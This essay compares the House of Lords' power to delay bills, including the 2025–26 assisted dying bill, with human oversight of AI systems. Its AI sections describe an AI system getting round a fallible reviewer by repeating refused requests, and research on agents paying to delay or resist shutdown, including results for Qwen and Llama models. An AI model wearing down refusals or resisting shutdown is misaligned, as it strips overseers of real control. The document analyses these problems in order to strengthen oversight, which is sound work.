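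Russell's *A Stronger Second Chamber* (2010) examined what happened after the Lords defeated the government on 274 separate points between 1999 and 2006. The government wholly or substantially accepted the Lords' position in 40% of cases, made very minor concessions in another 17%, and rejected it outright in 42%. Peers were more likely to get their way on major policies than on minor ones. In 2000 and 2007 they blocked bills to limit jury trials, and the government didn't use the Parliament Acts to pass either one.

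These figures show that the Lords had considerable influence, but not that all of it came from delay. Russell points out that ministers sometimes gave way because peers had the better technical argument or public opinion on their side. In other cases, ministers feared a rebellion by their own MPs. In 2008, for example, the government dropped a plan to hold terrorist suspects for up to 42 days without charge after the Lords rejected it. The Commons had passed the plan by only nine votes and might not have passed it again.

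Some of the Lords' influence leaves no public record. Since 1997, ministers have had to submit a plan for getting each bill through the Lords before they can introduce it. Russell reports that a bill may never reach Parliament if ministers can't convince their colleagues that it will pass. Nobody can count these bills, or tell how many would have become law without the Lords.

Missing evidence can also make the Lords look stronger than they are. Peers often back down in the first session because they know the Commons can override them in the next. The Hansard Society says it is impossible to estimate accurately how often the Act has had this effect.

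### The assisted dying bill

Delay can defeat a bill that a majority of MPs have approved. In June 2025 the Commons voted 314 to 291 for a bill to let terminally ill adults in England and Wales seek help to end their lives. A backbench MP had introduced it, so peers could debate it only on Fridays. AP's *Time runs out for assisted dying bill for England and Wales* (2026) reports that they proposed more than 1,200 amendments. The session ended in spring 2026 before the Lords had finished, so the bill failed without a final vote there.

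*Assisted dying will not become law after time runs out* (Clarke, 2026) reports that seven peers had proposed or sponsored more than 800 of the amendments. The bill's sponsor in the Lords said it had failed because of procedure, not on its merits. Opponents said they were trying to protect vulnerable people from coercion.

Supporters could still hope to use the Parliament Act, but nobody had ever used it for a backbencher's bill. England and Fox (2026) explain in *The assisted dying bill* that a backbencher doesn't control the Commons timetable and may need the government's help to pass the same bill again. Two earlier backbench bills, on a referendum on leaving the European Union and on hunting trophy imports, had failed in a second session. The Lords' power of delay is therefore close to a veto for most backbench bills.

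Supporters also had to keep the same text. The Hansard Society's *Must MPs choose between improving the assisted dying bill* (2026) points out that this rule applies even if both chambers think the bill could be better. The Commons can send the Lords a separate list of suggested amendments, but England and Fox found that it has formally done so only twice and that peers have never accepted one. In 2004 MPs offered to postpone the hunting ban until 2006. Peers didn't accept the offer, and the ban began in February 2005.

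An MP reintroduced the assisted dying bill, and in September 2026 the Commons rejected it by 286 votes to 270. Since June 2025, votes for the bill had fallen by 44 and votes against it by 5, so it failed because it had lost supporters. Some supporters had changed their minds. Christian Today's *MPs vote against assisted suicide in 'victory for hope, compassion and life'* quotes Janet Daby, who had voted for the earlier bill but said that her conscience was not at peace with her decision.

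The Lords never overruled the Commons, but their delay gave MPs another chance to reject the bill. If peers had approved it by spring, it would have become law before the September vote. They might instead have voted it down, so we can't be sure that the delay changed the result. A new bill would have to pass the Commons in two more sessions before the Parliament Act could apply, so the Lords could delay it for another year.

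Losing a bill for lack of time doesn't always change much. When the government called an early election in 2024, it lost its bill to ban tobacco sales to anyone born after 2008. The next government reintroduced the ban, and Parliament passed it in April 2026. Shops already couldn't sell tobacco to children, and nobody born after 2008 would turn 18 before 2027, so the delay of nearly two years made no difference to this part of the law.

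### Does a delaying chamber have voting power?

Researchers who study voting rules often measure a voter's power with the *Banzhaf index*. In a group of n voters, the index is the share of the 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways the others could vote in which that voter's choice decides whether a proposal passes. A voter who is never decisive scores zero, a standard requirement that *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (2022) sets out.

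We can apply the index to Parliament by treating each chamber as a single voter. If a bill needs both chambers, each is decisive only when the other votes yes, so each scores 1/2. If the Commons can pass the bill alone, it scores 1 and the Lords score 0.

| What counts as passing | Commons | Lords |
|---|---|---|
| The bill becomes law this session | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The bill becomes law eventually | 1 | 0 |

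The second row assumes that the Commons never changes its mind, so the index gives the Lords no weight for amendments they win by threatening delay, or for bills that MPs abandon after a delay. The first row counts this influence, but gives the Lords as much weight as they would have with a full veto. *Power Index Rankings in Bicameral Legislatures and the US Legislative System* (Powers, 2017) studies legislatures with such a veto, in which a bill needs a majority in each house.

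Ichikawa (2010), in *Veto power and the distribution of power under weighted voting*, extends a related measure, the Shapley-Shubik index, to vetoes that others can overturn by voting again. This works for vetoes that only a larger majority can overturn. But the Commons overrides the Lords by waiting rather than by winning a larger majority, so the extension doesn't measure the losses the delay causes.

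In *Strategic vs. Non-strategic Voting Power in the EU Council of Ministers*, Napel and Widgrén (2011) instead measure a player's effect on the policy that results when everyone acts strategically. They apply this to the European Union's *consultation procedure*, in which the European Commission proposes a law and the Council, which represents national governments, decides on it. Napel and Widgrén leave the European Parliament out of their model because it gives only a non-binding opinion. But the Council can't act until it has that opinion, and Parliament can delay giving it, though not indefinitely.

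*The Power to Delay* (Kardasheva, 2009) examined all 925 proposals completed under this procedure between May 1999 and April 2007 and found that Parliament could substantially influence laws by delaying its opinion. Its influence depended partly on the type of issue and on whether the Commission supported it. A strategic measure could include this influence if its model treated Parliament as a player and specified how much the Council minds waiting.

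## Do people control an AI system if they can only postpone what it does?

The House of Lords can gain from a delay because MPs may change their minds in the meantime, but an AI system that is refused permission may just repeat its request. Suppose a company's system wants to delete a large archive and needs a reviewer's approval. The reviewer refuses with probability 0.9 each day, but a refusal lapses overnight and the system makes the request again in the morning. Suppose also that the reviewer can't refuse more reliably, perhaps because whoever is on duty decides and some of them misread the request.

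The reviewer is then like the agent in the hold-or-release example that always holds. The system is certain to delete the archive eventually, after 10 days on average. If refusals were final, it would delete it only one time in ten.

| Period | Chance that the archive survives if refusals lapse | If refusals are final |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 90% | 90% |
| 7 days | 48% | 90% |
| 30 days | 4% | 90% |
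| For ever | 0% | 90% |

A manager can't tell from the first day's decisions whether refusals lapse or are final, and a longer log can be just as misleading. If refusals lapse, 100 proposals lead to about 1,000 decisions, of which 900 are refusals, and all 100 actions go ahead. If refusals are final, 100 proposals lead to 100 decisions, with about 90 refusals and 10 actions. In both cases, the refusal rate is 90% and a person has approved every action the system took. The share of refused proposals that later go ahead is a more useful measure, because it is 100% if refusals lapse and zero if they are final.

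A reviewer who could refuse every day without fail could keep the archive for ever, and would therefore control the outcome, even though each refusal lapses. But to have a 90% chance of keeping the archive through a year of daily requests, the reviewer could approve by mistake only about once in 3,500 decisions. If the system asked every hour, the same accuracy would give a 90% chance of keeping the archive for only about 15 days.

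### Tracking and tracing

The phrase *meaningful human control* comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where it describes the control people should keep over the use of force. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that having a person "in the loop" isn't enough, because that person may influence one part of a process but not the parts that matter more, or may have too little information to do anything except press a button when a light comes on. They start from Fischer and Ravizza's idea of guidance control, treat the machine as part of the process through which people decide and act, and propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

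The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. To test this, we ask what the system would do in other circumstances. One example is a program that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies correctly, but by detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf, so it wasn't tracking the animals.

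We can test the archive system in the same way. The reviewer has a strong reason to keep the archive if it holds the only copy of some medical records, and no reason to keep it if it holds duplicates. The system deletes the archive in both cases. The reviewer's reasons affect only the date, because a reviewer who doesn't object can approve the deletion on the first day.

However, the tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons count. The company's board may have decided to delete the archive, and given the reviewer time to check it but no power to prevent the deletion. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control without always following its operator's reasons, as long as it responds sufficiently to the relevant reasons of other people, such as designers or lawmakers. On this view, people may control the archive system even though the reviewer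 doesn't.

The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. An engineer who knows that refusals lapse and accepts responsibility for the consequences would meet this condition. But if the engineer relies on the reviewer to stop bad deletions, while the reviewer believes that refusals are final, nobody meets it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar gap between programmers who know a weapon's limits but don't feel responsible for its use, and commanders who feel responsible but overestimate the weapon.

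They also think operators should check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who skips this check and later can't avoid a collision may be to blame for skipping it. Designers have a duty to make such checks possible. The reviewer should therefore ask what happens to a refusal overnight, and the company should make it easy to find out.

*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes meaningful human control as the control needed to avoid *responsibility gaps*, cases where no moral agent is responsible for what a system does. But the company could close such a gap by making the engineer answerable for every deletion, without giving the reviewer any more power to prevent deletions.

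Chin and colleagues' definition of control requires people to meet their chosen goals reliably. By that definition, the reviewer arguably controls whether the archive lasts until tomorrow, but does not control whether it lasts for good.

### Obedience and vigilance

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define control through a system's response to a request to shut down. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It might manipulate a user into not ending the conversation, or open a new window after being told to stop. They call a system *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

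- *Obedience*: if a person asks it to shut down, it does so with probability 1.
- *Vigilance*: it ensures that the person asks whenever, on the information they have, letting it continue would be worse on average than shutting it down.
- *Caution*: shutting it down would not, on average, leave the person worse off than a neutral baseline.

The caution condition is included because a system could otherwise avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Carey and Everitt prove that a system meeting all three conditions does the person no harm on average. They also prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to a formal version of *non-obstruction*, which roughly means that the system would still serve the person if their wishes changed, as long as the change didn't make them less vigilant.

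Suppose we treat a refusal as a request to shut down one proposed action. The archive system is perfectly obedient if "shut down" means that the action doesn't happen today, but its probability of obeying is zero if "shut down" means that the action never happens. As with the forest fire in Bennett's example, the answer depends on whether we count the date as part of the outcome.

Carey and Everitt study a single request, but they note that a longer process can be divided into a series of such problems, one for each moment. The archive system then passes the obedience test every day, because it never deletes anything on a day when the reviewer refuses. But the arrangement fails on vigilance, because the reviewer should refuse a harmful deletion every time and does so only nine times in ten.

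Carey and Everitt defend requiring vigilance with probability 1, even though nobody is perfect, on the grounds that any lapse in vigilance leaves some cases in which the person comes to harm by failing to control the system. The archive example gives another reason for the requirement. A 10% error rate leads to a harmful deletion 10% of the time if refusals are final, but every time if they lapse, because the system can keep asking. How much vigilance people need therefore depends on how often the system can ask.

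The opposite problem arises when a system can delay its own shutdown. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a definition on which an agent that resists shutdown for a while doesn't count as resisting if it eventually shuts down. Because this definition depends only on the end state, it doesn't distinguish an agent that stops at once from one that does damage for a year and then stops. The paper acknowledges that Carey and Everitt's stricter conditions avoid this problem.

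### What can a monitor enforce by delay?

Computer scientists study a similar limit in the theory of *runtime enforcement*. A program called a monitor sits between a system and the outside world and alters the system's actions so that what gets through meets some requirement. According to *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018), Yliès Falcone and colleagues showed how to build monitors for most classes of requirement in a standard classification. Srinivas Pinisetty, Falcone and colleagues extended the theory to requirements about time. In *Runtime Enforcement of Timed Properties Revisited* (2014), for example, the monitor corrects a sequence of events by adding delays.

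Suppose a monitor must pass on every command in its original order but can hold each one for any finite time. It can guarantee a requirement only if every possible sequence of commands has a delayed version that meets the requirement.

| Requirement | Can delay guarantee it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 seconds between commands | Yes | Commands that arrive at 0, 1 and 2 seconds can leave at 0, 5 and 10 |
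| No command before 9 a.m. | Yes | The monitor holds early commands until 9 |
| A command by noon | No | The monitor can't send a command that hasn't arrived |
| The alarm sounds before the valve opens | No | The commands may arrive in the wrong order |
| The valve never opens | No | A delayed command to open the valve still opens it |

The last two requirements don't depend on when commands run. Delay changes only the timing of commands, not which ones run or their order. If a sequence of commands breaks one of these requirements, every delayed version breaks it too. So a monitor that can only delay commands can keep the valve shut until Friday, or for the next hundred years, but can't guarantee that the valve never opens.

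A monitor that can *suppress* commands can give that guarantee by dropping every command to open the valve. Holding such a command forever would have the same effect on the valve, so the difference between delay and suppression depends on the rule that every delay must end. If the monitor had to keep commands in order, holding one forever would block all later commands, whereas dropping it would let them through.

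A monitor that can only remove commands can't supply a missing one. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021), a paper on the computers that run industrial machinery, describes a monitor that can send commands to a machine when the controller fails to act correctly in time. The paper compares it with an earlier design that could suppress commands but not send them.

This theory concerns guarantees, so the archive's reviewer does worse by its standard than by the averages, because the reviewer can't guarantee even one day's delay. A monitor that held every deletion for 30 days would raise the archive's chance of lasting that long from 4% to 100%. That would greatly help anyone who needed a month to copy the archive, but it would do nothing to preserve the archive permanently.

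### Agents that don't mind when they stop

The power to stop a system permanently is useless if the system prevents people from using it. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to be neutral about when people shut them down. A *trajectory* is a possible sequence of an agent's states and actions that ends at shutdown. The proposed agents have *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST). They can prefer a productive ten-step trajectory to an unproductive ten-step trajectory, but have no preference between a ten-step trajectory and an eleven-step one.

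"Preference" here describes only behaviour. An agent prefers an option if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random. Most agents with ordinary preferences would care when they stopped. Suppose an agent that wants paperclips is indifferent between stopping today with 10 and stopping tomorrow with 12. It would prefer to continue if it could have 13 tomorrow. A POST agent would still choose at random if it could have a million tomorrow.

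Thornley proves that an agent that satisfies POST (Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories) and some further conditions will maximise its expected results while ignoring how likely it is to stop at each time. It behaves as if it were certain that it couldn't affect those probabilities, so it wouldn't give up anything of value just to make early shutdown less likely.

| Action | Result if shut down early | Result if shut down late | Chance of early shutdown | Average result |
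|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the shutdown button alone | 10 | 100 | 50% | 55 |
| Pay to interfere with the button | 9 | 99 | 10% | 90 |

An agent that maximises its average result interferes with the button. A POST agent has the same power to delay its shutdown, but it leaves the button alone because interfering gives a worse result for either length of life.

One objection is that such an agent would make foolish trades. Suppose it can swap a long trajectory for a short one, then swap the short one for a long one slightly worse than the first. Each swap is between trajectories of different lengths, so the agent might make both and end up worse off than it started. An agent that foresaw this might change its preferences to avoid it. Thornley replies that the agent can instead make a plan and stick to it, refusing any trajectory worse than one it has already given up. Some philosophers think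 it is irrational to let past options affect a choice this way, but Thornley points out that engineers only need to be able to train agents that do it.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested a training method that encourages agents to vary when they shut down. In simple grid worlds, agents collected coins and could press a button to delay shutdown. Each time an agent repeated an earlier choice of shutdown time, it received less reward per coin. The researchers also trained two small language models on written choices between short and long tasks, then gave them 500 new problems in which they could give something up to make a later shutdown more likely.

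| Model | Average probability of paying to delay shutdown, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42% | 23% |

Training roughly halved the behaviour but didn't eliminate it. The Llama model also became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have given better results for every length of life. Thornley's theory doesn't call for that reluctance. These results are encouraging for a new method, but the models made choices in written problems and had no real shutdown to avoid.

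In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that neutrality can reduce an agent's performance by an unlimited amount. In one of his examples, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. A neutral agent presses it half the time, however many coins the longer game offers. If the short game yields 1 coin and the long one 101, the agent averages 51 coins when it could always get 101. With two possible lengths, it averages at least half of the best possible total. But if there were ten possible lengths and only the longest yielded any coins, it would average a tenth.

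Cullen and colleagues measure an agent's usefulness against the best it could have done in a life of the same length, so their measure leaves out this loss. They accept that the total number of coins is closer to what people usually mean by usefulness. But an agent trained to maximise that total would prefer a longer life whenever it offered more coins, and so might resist shutdown.

Thorstad also questions whether the loss is necessary. A request to stop is evidence that continuing may be dangerous, so an agent that cares about people's wishes may have good reason to comply. Thornley intends POST for cases where training has failed to produce such an agent, and calls it a third line of defence. They therefore disagree partly about how likely such failures are.

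Another problem is that a POST agent might create other agents that resist shutdown. In a comment on their work, Cullen and colleagues concede that POST alone doesn't rule this out if creating them gives better results for every possible lifespan. They expect people to notice such attempts, since a POST agent wouldn't give anything up to hide them in order to avoid shutdown.

Even a perfectly neutral agent might defeat the archive's reviewer. A refusal doesn't shut the agent down, so neutrality about shutdown gives it no reason to accept the refusal. If deleting the archive helps with its task, asking again tomorrow improves its prospects however long it runs, provided it is still running then. To prevent the deletion, people would have to shut the agent down or make the refusal final.

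### Do the rules require a power to stop?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* systems, which include some used in recruitment, education and policing. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to decide not to use the system and to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. They must also be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it safely.

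Article 14 requires more than the power to pause a system, because it also covers overriding or reversing an output, which controls the outcome, while an interruption might control only the timing. But it doesn't specify how long an override must last, or who may restart a system after a halt. The archive's owner could argue that each refusal overrides that day's request, and that the next morning's request is a new output. This seems a poor reading, because oversight under the Article is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and an override that lapses before anyone has dealt with the risk does little to achieve that.

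Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match unless at least two people have separately confirmed it. If two reviewers each approved a false match with probability 0.1, independently of each other, both would approve it with probability 0.01. But if the system could resubmit the match every day, somebody would still act on it eventually. The second reviewer would only increase the average delay from 10 days to 100.

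These duties were originally due to apply to high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027, according to a Commission proposal published by the Council of the EU. On 19 November 2025, the Commission announced a plan to postpone them, as *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (Armangau, 2025) reported that day. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025) gives 2 December 2027 as the proposed final date for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and 2 August 2028 for those covered by product-safety law. The software company viso.ai's guide, *Everything You Need to Know About the Digital Omnibus on AI*, presents these as the dates that now apply and notes that the oversight duties have not been simplified.

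The British government's call of 30 November 2026 is broader but less specific. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham urges nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". One of the four proposed safeguards is that people can tell when AI is going wrong "and step in". Stepping in could mean stopping a system for good, correcting it or pausing it for an hour. "Always" suggests lasting control, but the announcement doesn't mention a power to stop or override a system.

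The call is a starting point for negotiations, so later texts may be clearer. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Britain hopes an agreement will be signed at a G20 summit in November 2027 and wants human control "at every level" of AI development. Negotiators could settle the question by requiring that a refusal or halt stay in force until an authorised person lifts it.

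### What happens before the next request

The argument against counting postponement as control is that the reviewer can't save the archive. A person who wants to prevent something but can only delay it has failed by their own standard. It would be misleading to tell the people whose records are in the archive that a human controls what happens to it.

The case in favour is that delay gives people time to do something else. Suppose each refusal alerts a manager who can cancel the request permanently, and let c be the chance that the manager does so before the next morning. Cancellation is then a second possible outcome, like the repair in the hold-or-release example, and the archive survives for good with probability 0.9c/(0.1 + 0.9c).

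| Chance that a refusal leads to cancellation overnight | Chance that the archive survives for good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 5% | 31% |
| 20% | 64% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 100% | 90% |

The top row is the original example, and the bottom row is equivalent to making refusals final. Protection rises quickly between the two. If only one refusal in 11 leads to cancellation, the archive survives 45% of the time, half as often as it would if refusals were final.

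People have control here because the reviewer can delay the deletion and the manager can cancel it. The manager doesn't have this control alone, because without the reviewer, the system would delete the archive before the manager knew about it.

The reviewer may be able to change the outcome without a manager if the system revises its request to avoid waiting, as a government might amend a bill to avoid a delay in the House of Lords. For example, the system might offer to copy the medical records elsewhere before it deletes the archive.
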